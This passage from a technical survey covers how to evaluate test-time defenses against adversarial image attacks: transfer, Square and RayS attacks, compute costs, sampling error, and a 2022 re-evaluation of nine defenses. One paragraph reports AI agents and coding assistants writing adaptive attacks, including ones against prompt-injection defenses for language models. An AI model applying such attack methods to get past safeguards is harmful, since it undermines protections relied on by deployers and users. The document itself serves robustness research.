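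With the budget enforced, Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test of a stronger model that used all 54 layers. This is compatible with the 13.6% from Zhang and colleagues, since the models differ and both figures are upper bounds. Both are well below the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and most people agreed with the model's wrong answers, choosing "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, it is unfair to judge the model by the original label. But two selected images and a short list of answers are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations had a recognisable meaning and others did not. Measuring how many attacks Fort's objection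 covers would require showing people a random sample of the successful ones.

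## Transfer and black-box attacks

Some attacks get around gradient masking because they don't need the defense's gradient. A transfer attack computes perturbations on one model, usually the static one, and tries them on the defended model. A black-box attack submits images to the defended model and uses only its outputs. Both take little work to set up and belong in an evaluation even when a gradient attack seems to be working, because either might give a lower robust accuracy.

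### Combining attacks image by image

An evaluator who has run several attacks should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. For a set of attacks $\mathcal A$ and $n$ test images,

$$R_{\mathcal A}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1\big[F(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\ \le\ \min_{a\in\mathcal A}R_a ,$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7. Separately they leave 50% and 60% robust accuracy, but only three images survive both, so the figure to report is 30%.

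*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this per-image count, but notes that the result is often very close to that of the strongest single attack. AutoAttack applies it automatically by running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack because its attacks are diverse.

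For a test-time defense, the combined figure can be well below the best single one. SODEF's differential-equation layer is designed to make nearby starting points converge, so that the effect of a small perturbation fades. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, attached it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and measured these robust accuracies at 8/255:

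| Attack | Static model | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| Worst case for each image | 53.69% | 57.76% |

On the static model, targeted APGD alone lowers accuracy almost as much as all four attacks together. With SODEF, the strongest single attack is Square, and combining all four lowers accuracy by a further 4.45 points. Square is the only one of the four that uses no gradients, and it is the weakest on the static model, which suggests that SODEF masks gradients.

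On a randomized defense, testing each attack's final image only once has much the same effect as the worst-of-$n$ rule. Running every final image many times, with the same counting rule each time, removes most of this effect.

### The static model as the baseline

The main test of a test-time defense is whether the defended model beats its own static model under the same attacks. In the table above, SODEF appears to add 4.07 points.

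AutoAttack tends to overestimate how much robustness a test-time defense adds, because it was made for static models and is more likely to miss adversarial examples on the defended model. Testing the defended model on the static model's adversarial examples takes little compute and can reduce this bias. Croce and colleagues recommend doing this along with black-box attacks.

### Transfer attacks and the clean-image error

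The static model is a natural source of perturbations because it usually shares nearly all its weights with the defended model. A copy of the defense modified to be easier to attack can be a better source, as was the copy of *Ensemble everything everywhere* without CrossMax. Perturbations from either source stay within the same budget, so any that fool the defended model are valid adversarial examples.

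Surviving a transfer attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a transfer attack's success depends on how similar the target model is to the model used to craft the attack. A defense that transforms the image before classifying it may survive only because its weaknesses differ from those of the original model.

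AutoAttack's library can also spoil a transfer test, because it returns a perturbed image only when an attack fools the model under attack. If every attack fails, it returns the clean image. It also returns the clean version of any image the model misclassified from the start, because it never attacks those. This doesn't affect the static model's own score, but a transfer test needs a perturbed version of every image.

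The static model in the SODEF experiment classified 85.48% of clean images correctly and 53.69% under AutoAttack. The library would therefore return perturbed versions of only the 31.79% that the attack caused the model to misclassify, and the other 68.21% of the images would be clean. If a defense agrees with the static model on clean images, it correctly classifies all the images that the static model classified correctly under attack, because they are returned without perturbations. Its score cannot fall below the static model's robust accuracy, and each adversarial example that it happens to correct raises the score further, so the test could never detect that such a defense reduces robustness.

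Croce and colleagues measured the effect on SODEF. Transferring AutoAttack's output from the static model left 60.9% accuracy, seven points above the static model's 53.9%. They then ran APGD on the static model and transferred the high-loss images it found, which left 52.2%, 1.7 points below the static model. Two things changed between these tests, since the second set replaced the clean images in the first and also contained images chosen for high loss. High loss helps with transfer because an image that barely fools the static model may not fool a slightly different one.

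The evaluations of two other defenses in the 2022 study had the same error. It matters most when the static model is robust. It matters less for an unprotected CLIP, because AutoAttack fools the model on almost every image it classifies correctly and so returns few images unchanged. To avoid the error, an evaluator can save the highest-loss image from each attack, whether or not the attack succeeded, then check how many saved images are identical to the originals.

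Kang and colleagues reported that PGD run directly on a CIFAR-10 version of SODEF left accuracy at 55.59%, while PGD perturbations transferred from a ResNet-18 with no differential-equation layer left it at 34%. They suggested gradient masking as a possible explanation.

### Square Attack

A score-based attack submits an image and receives the model's score for every class. Some such attacks estimate a gradient from small differences in the scores, but if a defense has flattened the gradient, the estimate will be flat too. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, makes large random changes instead and keeps those that help. It tries to lower the margin

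$$M(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x),$$

which is negative once the model misclassifies the image.

The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. At each iteration, it picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation throughout the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel. It submits the new image to the model and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The search ends when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

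The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack finds a rough pattern quickly with large squares and then refines it with small ones. With 10,000 iterations, their area halves eight times, at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If the first square covers 80% of a CIFAR-10 image, the side length falls from 29 pixels to two.

Square Attack keeps the perturbation at the edge of the budget, except at pixels that reach black or white. This suits l-infinity attacks, whose successful perturbations usually change nearly every pixel value by the maximum amount. Square Attack can cross flat regions and jumps that would stop PGD, but it still needs informative scores. If the defended model returns almost the same scores for every image it assigns to a class, the attack has no basis for choosing which changes to keep.

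### RayS

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The label is the same everywhere on one side of the decision boundary, so the attack has to find the boundary and measure how far away it is. RayS does this along straight lines from the clean image. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, restrict the search to directions $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. Moving a distance $r$ in such a direction changes every pixel value by $r$, except where it reaches 0 or 1. The attack looks for the direction with the shortest distance to an error:

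```
v = (+1, …, +1),  r = 1
for 1, 2, 4, 8, … blocks:
    for each block of the image:
        w = v with every sign in the block reversed
        query the label at x + r·w
        if it is still correct:  discard w
        otherwise:  binary search between 0 and r for the boundary
                    v = w,  r = the distance found
```

RayS avoids most of the work of binary search by first testing each new direction with one query at the best distance found so far. Suppose that distance is 0.040 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Reversing the direction's signs in the top half of the image gives a correct label at 0.040, so RayS discards the new direction after one query. Reversing them in the bottom half gives a wrong label, so the boundary in that direction is closer than 0.040, and RayS starts a binary search. The label is correct at 0.020, so the search moves outwards to 0.030,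 where the label is wrong. This point is an adversarial example within the budget. Chen and Gu's printed pseudocode swaps the two branches of the binary search, which matters to anyone implementing RayS from the paper.

RayS has no step size or loss function to tune. It reduced the accuracy of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to 54.0% and 57.3%, while 100 steps of PGD reduced it slightly further, to 50.6% and 56.3%. Chen and Gu also tested models trained by newer methods whose inventors had claimed better robustness. A model trained with feature scattering had 70.4% accuracy under PGD but 44.5% under RayS, and one trained with adversarial interpolation had 75.3% under PGD but 46.9% under RayS. Chen and Gu allowed up to 40,000 queries per image and found that accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 iterations.

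### The Anti-Adversary defense

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2021) proposed a purifier that makes the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. The defense finds the static model's label $\hat y$ for the submitted image, takes two signed-gradient steps of size 0.15 to lower the cross-entropy for $\hat y$, and classifies the result. Together the steps can change a pixel value by 0.30, nearly ten times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

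If the steps never change the label, the defended model makes the same decisions as the static model, so its true robust accuracy is the same. In practice the steps change very few labels. Across five classifiers on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.04 points.

However, the defense greatly changes the scores and gradients. They now come from a point deep inside the predicted class, where they barely indicate how close the submitted image is to the boundary. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the static model with the highest reported robustness. The RayS and transfer results are from Croce and colleagues, and the others are from Alfarra and colleagues.

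| Attack | Static model | With Anti-Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 63.81% | 80.65% |
| Square | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| AutoAttack | 60.53% | 79.21% |
| RayS, 10,000 queries | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Transfer from the static model | not applicable | 63.7% |

Square and RayS are about equally strong on the static model. The defense makes Square 14.5 points less effective but does not weaken RayS, because RayS does not use the model's scores. The transfer attack also bypasses the defense and is more effective than RayS.

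Alfarra and colleagues recognised that any image that fools the static model will also fool the defended one. The defended model therefore cannot be more robust, so the static model's robust accuracy is an upper bound on the defended model's, not a lower bound as they concluded. By their own measurements, this bound is about 60.5%, yet their headline figure for the defended model was 79.21%.

They also proved that SimBA, a score-based attack that changes an image along one direction at a time, needs more queries to fool the defended model and fails completely if the defense's step is at least as large as SimBA's. The proof assumes that the defense moves along the same direction SimBA has just tried, so the two steps partly or wholly cancel. This cancellation explains why an attacker who follows the defended scores makes slow progress, but it does not remove any adversarial examples.

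Alfarra and colleagues consider black-box attackers more realistic than attackers who know the defense, since commercial services often reveal only a model's predictions. Their defense slows down attackers who rely on its scores, but anyone who receives scores also receives the label, which is all the RayS attack needs. The gain therefore disappears in the black-box setting as well.

### When a black-box attack fails

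A black-box attack can fail because it is weak, even when the model is vulnerable. Kang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier with no defense layer, using perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Square alone would have made the classifier look robust, since it reduced accuracy only from 88.00% on clean images to 84.52%. The full AutoAttack suite, which includes Square, reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

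Running an attack on the static model first shows whether the attack is strong enough to test the defense. Alfarra and colleagues tested Anti-Adversary with two decision-based attacks on 100 images. Boundary Attack left 86% accuracy with and without the defense. QEBA left 85% without it and 86% with it, a difference of one image that they called a notable improvement. Clean accuracy was 88%, so the attacks lowered the static model's accuracy by only two and three points, while AutoAttack lowers it to about 60%. Both attacks were too weak to show whether the defense worked.

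A failed attack is more informative if the same attack, with the same number of queries, lowers the static model's accuracy nearly as much as a good gradient attack does. RayS meets this standard on the adversarially trained classifiers that Chen and Gu tested, where it came within 3.4 points of PGD. If it then lowered a defended version's accuracy much less, the defense would at least be obstructing a search that uses neither gradients nor scores. Randomness in the defense could still be the cause. Square might accept a bad change because of one lucky draw. RayS might record an error at a distance where the model is usually correct, then reject every later direction that does not produce an error at that distance. Fixing the seed or taking a majority vote for each query prevents this, though voting multiplies the number of runs.

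Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for SODEF are ambiguous. Running the differential equation for 8 time units instead of 6 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.33% to 78.80%, while clean accuracy stayed at 88.00%. Either vanishing gradients or a real gain in stability could cause this jump. The Square attack left accuracy at 87.20% and 86.33% for the two models, so it barely affected even the 6-unit model, which AutoAttack almost completely broke. Transferring high-loss perturbations from the 6-unit model to the 8-unit one would be a better test.

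## The cost of defending and attacking

The computation that an adaptive attack needs for one image is the product of four factors:

$$\text{cost}=T\times S\times m\times(c_{\text{forward}}+c_{\text{backward}}),$$

where $T$ is the number of iterations, $S$ the number of restarts and $m$ the number of EOT samples per step. The terms in brackets are the costs of one forward and one backward pass through the defended model. In a black-box attack, $T$ is the number of queries and there is no backward pass.

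### Counting passes for Hedge Defense

Croce and colleagues report that Hedge Defense, with its 20 purification steps, needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes of the network to classify one image. Their attack ran 50 iterations for each of five target classes, which amounts to five restarts, and drew 4 samples per iteration, for a total of $5\times50\times4=1{,}000$ forward passes through the defended model per image. Because they used the identity approximation, each sample needed only one further backward pass, through the classifier.

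| Model under attack | Forward passes of the whole model | Network passes for each, including the attack's own backward pass | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model, no EOT | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Copy of the defense with 5 steps | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Full defense with 20 steps | 1,000 | 42 | 42,000 |

Attacking the copy took less than a third of the computation that attacking the full defense would have. Exact gradients would have taken more, because each purification step would need its own second-order term. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hedge Defense takes 189 milliseconds per image on CLIP. At that speed, the forward passes alone for 1,000 images would take more than two days.

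Black-box checks can take even more compute. RayS with 10,000 queries would need 410,000 network passes per image on the full defense. A transfer attack needs only the 500 passes on the static model and one defended classification to test the result, so it makes sense to run it first.

### What defenses cost to run

Croce and colleagues timed all nine defenses in their study against the static models underneath.

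| Defense | Main computation for each image | Time relative to the static model |
|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solving a differential equation | 2× |
| Qian and colleagues | One gradient step | 4× |
| Anti-Adversary | Two gradient steps | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | Ten gradient steps on a discriminator | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | 20 gradient steps | 46× |
| Closed-loop control | Five rounds of adjusting the controls | 59× |
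| Yoon and colleagues | Ten purifications of ten steps | 176× |
| Mao and colleagues | 40 gradient steps on a contrastive loss | 407× |
| Shi and colleagues | Eleven purifications of five steps | 518× |

These times depend on the hardware, the classifier and the quality of the code. Closed-loop control needs only five forward and four backward passes, yet it took 59 times as long as the static model.

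Timings for CLIP defenses vary even more between papers. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) introduced a defense that corrects CLIP's embedding of an image by comparing it with the embeddings of five altered copies. They timed it on an RTX A6000 GPU, while Nie and colleagues used an RTX 4090 and a CLIP model that splits the image into smaller patches. R-TPT tunes the text prompt for each image using many altered copies, and TTE averages the predictions for several copies. CSR, Nie and colleagues' own defense, optimises only the images that its gate flags as suspicious. All times are in milliseconds per image.

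| Method | Su and Balogh | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| TTE | not timed | 5.4 |
| ATAC | 18 | not timed |
| CSR | not timed | 4.2 clean, 26 attacked |
| Anti-Adversary | not timed | 32 |
| TTC | 21 | 35 |
| R-TPT | 916 | 176 |
| Hedge Defense | not timed | 189 |

R-TPT takes 252 times as long as undefended CLIP in one column and 52 times as long in the other. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measurement, 533 milliseconds on a different CLIP model. Part of the spread may come from differences in the number of classes, since R-TPT recomputes the text embeddings whenever it changes the prompt.

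Running time can also understate computation. TTE encodes several copies of each image but takes only 1.6 times as long as CLIP, probably because a GPU working on one image has spare capacity to process the copies in parallel. A busy server lacks that spare capacity, so a paper should report the number of forward and backward passes as well as the time.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Comparing a defended model only with its own static model shows whether the defense adds robustness, but not whether it is a good use of the extra computation. The same computation could be used to run a plain ensemble or a larger static model.

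Jang and colleagues tested their defense, T-VSS, alongside a weighted ensemble. T-VSS encodes 64 versions of an image and learns one small correction to apply to all the embeddings. The ensemble is T-VSS without the correction. It gives more weight to versions whose embeddings agree with those of others. The table gives average robust accuracy on eight datasets under PGD attacks computed on undefended CLIP.

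| Method | ResNet-50, at 1/255 | ViT-B/16, at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Plain ensemble | 40.4% | 31.8% |
| Weighted ensemble | 44.6% | 38.4% |
| R-TPT | 45.2% | 39.9% |
| T-VSS | 48.5% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain comes from looking at many altered versions of the image. R-TPT also tunes its prompt, which requires backpropagation through the text encoder, but this puts it only 0.6 and 1.5 points ahead of the weighted ensemble. T-VSS's correction adds more and takes little compute because it works on stored embeddings. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, T-VSS with 16 versions matched R-TPT with 64 in about a sixth of the time. However, the attacker in these tests did not know about any of the defenses, so the ranking could change under adaptive attacks. An ensemble is also easy to attack adaptively because averaging is differentiable.

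A larger adversarially trained CLIP is a better baseline than a larger undefended one, because undefended CLIP has almost no robust accuracy at any size. Nie and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between R-TPT on a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, on the larger ViT-L/14. Judging by the number of weights and image patches, the larger model needs about 18 times as much computation per image as the small one. In Su and Balogh's timing, R-TPT on the small model took 252 times as long as the small model without it.

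| Dataset group | R-TPT on the small model, clean / attacked | FARE on the large model, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| General objects | 72.9% / 41.9% | 75.3% / 74.6% |
| Fine-grained categories | 71.4% / 45.4% | 63.9% / 57.6% |
| Scenes | 38.7% / 29.6% | 32.7% / 32.5% |
| Specialised domains | 35.7% / 27.2% | 32.7% / 32.4% |

FARE has higher robust accuracy in every group but lower clean accuracy in three of the four. Ten steps of PGD at 1/255 is a weak attack on either model. The comparison probably favours R-TPT, because the paper defines its attacks on CLIP's own encoders, which would make the attack oblivious to R-TPT's defence but direct against FARE.

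The static model also needs compute for training. Su and Balogh consider the compute required for adversarial fine-tuning prohibitive, but fine-tuning happens only once, while a test-time defense uses extra compute on every image. If fine-tuning the large model takes two passes over a million images, with ten attack steps and one training step per image, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total is 66 million forward passes of the large model, or about 1.2 billion of the small one. R-TPT's additional compute at test time would exceed that after about five million images.

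### Sampling error

Expensive defenses force evaluators to economise, most often by testing fewer images. If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ either way. At 60% accuracy this gives:

| Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 256 | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

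Papers sometimes report a much smaller margin of error. Croce and colleagues, for example, give Hedge Defense's robust accuracy on one model as 61.1% ± 0.14 on 1,000 images. A margin that small can only measure how much the result varies when the defense makes new random choices on the same images. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images.

A comparison between two models is more precise if both face the same images, because images that are easy or hard for both cancel out. Suppose a defense raises accuracy on 1,000 images from 60% to 62%. With separate sets of images, the interval for the difference would be ±4.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With the same images, only those on which the models differ matter. If the defense corrects $g$ images and spoils $l$, the interval is about

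$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}} .$$

If a defense corrects 30 predictions and spoils 10, the paired interval is ±1.2 points, so its two-point gain is unlikely to be chance. If it corrects 130 and spoils 110, the interval widens to ±3.0 points, and the same gain could be chance. Papers rarely report these two counts, although they are easy to record. Without them, it is hard to tell whether SODEF's 1.7-point deficit against its static model is real. AID-Purifier's 5.5-point deficit on CIFAR-10 exceeds even the unpaired interval of ±4.4 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

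### Shorter attacks and cheaper copies

Testing fewer images can raise or lower the measured accuracy, but using fewer steps or EOT samples usually raises it. An evaluator with a fixed compute budget should therefore usually prefer a strong attack on fewer images. Ten million defended passes would allow 1,000 passes on each of 10,000 images, or 10,000 passes on each of 1,000. The second choice widens the confidence interval from about one point to three. This is often worthwhile, since a longer attack lowered AID-Purifier's robust accuracy on SVHN by four points and that of one of the web-page purifiers by 15.

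The evaluator can also save computation, as AutoAttack does, by running the long attack only on images that survive a cheap one.

The attack on Yoon and colleagues' purifier takes ten steps with 200 noise samples each. This requires 42,000 forward passes per image if each sample is a single purification, and more if it is the full set of ten. Croce and colleagues used 100 steps on SODEF's static model, and a longer attack on the purifier might have lowered its accuracy below 33.7%.

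An evaluator can attack a copy of the defense that uses less compute and still get a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the final images are tested on the full defense. For Hedge Defense, that test takes 41 network passes, compared with 12,000 for the attack. Accuracy measured on the copy instead can overstate or understate the full defense's robustness.

Sometimes even the final test is too large to run, as with Mao and colleagues' purifier. Croce and colleagues used a smaller batch size and checked this version by repeating the original oblivious tests. Accuracy was 67.0% under AutoAttack and 63.9% under a stronger transfer attack, compared with the published 67.79% and 63.83%. This suggests that the smaller batch size had little effect on the defense, at least against oblivious attacks.

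### Attack cost as security

Su and Balogh describe ATAC as effective against adaptive attacks in the computation they require as well as in robustness. Cryptography offers a good precedent for treating the computation an attack requires as protection. Anyone can break a cipher in principle by trying every key, but this would take too long. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. When a test-time defense becomes ten times slower, however, the attacker and the defender both need ten times as much computation.

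The defender can easily use more compute than the attacker, because the defense must run on every image while the attacker needs to target only the few that matter. At Su and Balogh's speed for R-TPT, an attack that makes 1,000 passes through the defense takes about 15 minutes, or 45 if each forward pass is followed by a backward pass that takes twice as long. A service that classifies a million images a day would need 254 GPU-hours daily to run R-TPT, compared with one for undefended CLIP.

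ATAC is fast, so its running time offers little protection against attacks. It uses a horizontal flip and four fixed rotations, so the attacker needs no EOT. At the measured speed, five restarts of 100 steps would take about half a minute per image. Attackers can often avoid the long running time of slower defenses by transferring perturbations from the static model or from a shortened copy of the defense.

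Randomness is a partial exception because it can force the attacker to average many runs while the defender needs only one. But the number of samples the attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise, so the advantage is modest compared with a cipher's, and more noise tends to lower clean accuracy. The number of queries an attack needs also matters more when the attacker can reach the model only through a service that limits them, but that limit works with or without a test-time defense.

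A paper that claims attacks require a lot of computation must state how much and give evidence that no attack works with less. Establishing that no such attack exists is as hard as establishing robustness itself.

### Automating the design of attacks

Designing an adaptive attack also takes expert time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this process for thirteen defenses published at leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers already included adaptive attacks. For each defense, the evaluators read the paper and code, guessed where the defense might fail, built a loss to exploit the weakness and revised it when the attack stalled. They circumvented all thirteen with known techniques, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have worked on every defense, and they concluded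 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the process. Their program searches over combinations of attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the defended network. It first tries removing each operation or replacing its backward pass with an approximation, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. Then it tries many attacks on a small set of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. After finding a good attack, it searches for another that works on the images the first failed to fool. It always checks the results on the original defense.

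An attacker may choose a different attack for every image, so it is legitimate here to choose an attack by its performance on the test images, which would be cheating in most of machine learning. Yao and colleagues tested their program on 24 defenses. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the rest it did about as well or slightly better. The program can only combine techniques already in its library, and they left inventing new ones to experts.

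Language models can write code outside such a library. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can attack a defense given its code, a working forward pass and 1,000 images. It has 51 implementations from research repositories and 24 rewritten as clear teaching exercises. An agent succeeds if it brings robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's computation but ask researchers to report it.

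The agent attacked each defense in four steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in the first version of the paper, it produced a working forward pass for 31 of the 51 defenses, useful gradients for 22, a successful single-step attack for 13 and a successful PGD attack for 11. Its main difficulties were the ones that human evaluators face. In one case it got past a non-differentiable operation by writing a gradient that was just the sum of the pixels, which gave PGD no useful direction. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a way around them. Old code was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1.

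In the final July 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, respectively. The success criterion is lenient, since a defense with 90% clean accuracy counts as broken if an attack lowers its accuracy to 44%, even if a better attack would lower it to zero. Because some implementations simplify the original defense or use poor settings, a success on the benchmark does not show whether the published defense works.

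Later results concern language models, but the task is similar. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), coding assistants read the code of three defenses against prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model processes. The assistants then wrote adaptive attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60%. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 existing attack algorithms and let them repeatedly write and test new ones within a fixed compute budget. Their white-box attacks outperformed all the existing methods. Yao and colleagues' program could not invent algorithms as these agents did, and the agents' results make the 2025 benchmark scores a poor guide to what agents can now do against image defenses.

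Because attacks are cheap to design, computation is the main obstacle to evaluating slow defenses. The agents in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense and averaged 19 to 45 minutes on each. At Su and Balogh's speed, R-TPT would take 15 minutes to classify the benchmark's 1,000 images once. An attack that runs each image through the defense 1,000 times would take more than ten days for the forward passes alone.

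## The 2022 study of nine test-time defenses

Croce and colleagues presented their re-evaluation of nine test-time defenses at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. Two earlier studies had similarly re-evaluated other groups of newly published defenses, with equally lopsided results. The counts from the three studies are not quite comparable because the defenses were chosen differently in each.

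### Two earlier studies

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. They excluded two defenses that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and six of those failed completely. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' original method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255, consistent with its paper's claims. The other method kept 15% against perturbations half that size. Since the sample covers a whole conference, seven in nine is a reasonable estimate of how common obfuscated gradients were there.

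In 2017, almost no papers on defenses included an adaptive attack. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the newer evaluations were reliable. They chose thirteen defenses, each to illustrate a different idea, and published all the results. None of the defenses was as robust as claimed. Before publication, they showed the attacks to the defenses' inventors, who acknowledged that the attacks worked in twelve cases and did not reply in the thirteenth.

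Many of the original papers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense and reused it without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The 2022 study made this kind of comparison for every defense it tested.

### How the study worked

Croce and colleagues chose nine recent defenses that run an iterative algorithm at test time, and left out those that only randomise the input. They wanted to cover both input purification and model adaptation, as well as all the usual components. An appendix lists 14 other test-time defenses, including PixelDefend and DiffPure. Most of these were either older defenses that others had already analysed or too new to include. The nine are therefore not a random sample, and their results cannot give a failure rate for test-time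 defenses in general.

The attacker had full knowledge of the defense, apart from its random draws, unless a paper or its code clearly defined a different threat model. The study compared the defenses on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for the closed-loop control defense. The paper on that defense had reported only 11% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the study tested its strongest claim, which was at 2/255.

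The 2022 study used the defenses' original code and trained models wherever it could. It had to rebuild Hedge Defense and closed-loop control in part or in full, so it first repeated the original, weaker attack on each to check that the rebuilt version behaved like the published one. The Hedge Defense result matched well, but closed-loop control was the least exact replication of the nine.

### Results

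The first five defenses in the table use an adversarially trained static model. The other four use a static model with little or no robustness.

| Defense | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Attack used in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | APGD transferred from the static model |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | APGD with BPDA and EOT on a shortened copy, plus transfer from the static model |
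| Anti-Adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | RayS |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | APGD with BPDA |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Closed-loop control, at 2/255 | 50% (34.5% when reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA, averaged along the purification path |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | APGD through the full defense |
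| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | APGD through the full defense, with EOT |

All nine papers had overestimated their defense's robustness. Of the five defenses with a robust static model, four scored lower than that model alone and Anti-Adversary scored the same. The other four improved on their static models by between 3.7 points (Shi and colleagues' purifier) and 33.7 points (Yoon and colleagues' purifier). But even 33.7% is about half of what the best adversarially trained models achieved at the time.

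The same four defenses lost more than half of their reported accuracy, mostly because their weak static models left room for a larger error. The first five reported accuracies were too high by about 5 to 13 points, while those of the three weak-model defenses tested at 8/255 were too high by 36 to 52. The smaller errors are easier to miss, but they were still large enough to make a defense that added nothing look like an improvement.

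The deficits of one or two points for Hedge Defense and Mao and colleagues' purifier could be due to chance, so they do not show that these defenses reduce robustness. The evidence that SODEF does so is stronger because it fell below its static model in two further tests. One used a larger static model with 66.56% robust accuracy. SODEF appeared to raise this to 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy was 65.02% under transferred APGD and 64.20% when an image had to be classified correctly under both attacks. In the other test, Lee and Kim used full gradients to attack the smaller version of SODEF.

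The figures are comparable only within a row, because the attacks differ in strength. For instance, a transfer attack was stronger than RayS on Anti-Adversary.

### No single best attack

Six of the nine reported figures came mainly from attacks on a static model. The original attacks on the other three defenses, SODEF, Anti-Adversary and Yoon and colleagues' purifier, targeted the defended model itself but relied on misleading gradients or scores.

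The best attack varied by defense. Transferring perturbations from the static model gave the lowest robust accuracy for SODEF but was much too weak against AID-Purifier. The identity approximation worked well on AID-Purifier but poorly on Yoon and colleagues' purifier. RayS was useful against Anti-Adversary but would have been impractical against the slowest purifiers.

Nearly all the techniques already existed, as they had for Tramèr and colleagues' attacks. The evaluators' work was to identify which part of each defense had obstructed the original attack and choose a technique to get around it.

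### Recommendations and limits

Croce and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a test-time defense should:

- transfer attacks from the static model and perhaps other models, making sure to include high-loss images that failed to fool the source model
- check with black-box attacks such as Square and RayS that the defended model is more robust than the static one
- attack the full defense with APGD, using several losses and restarts
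- try BPDA with various approximations if the gradients fail
- use EOT against randomness, or fix the seed at each step
- write an attack specific to the defense, and expect it to be stronger than the non-adaptive ones

They also ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation.

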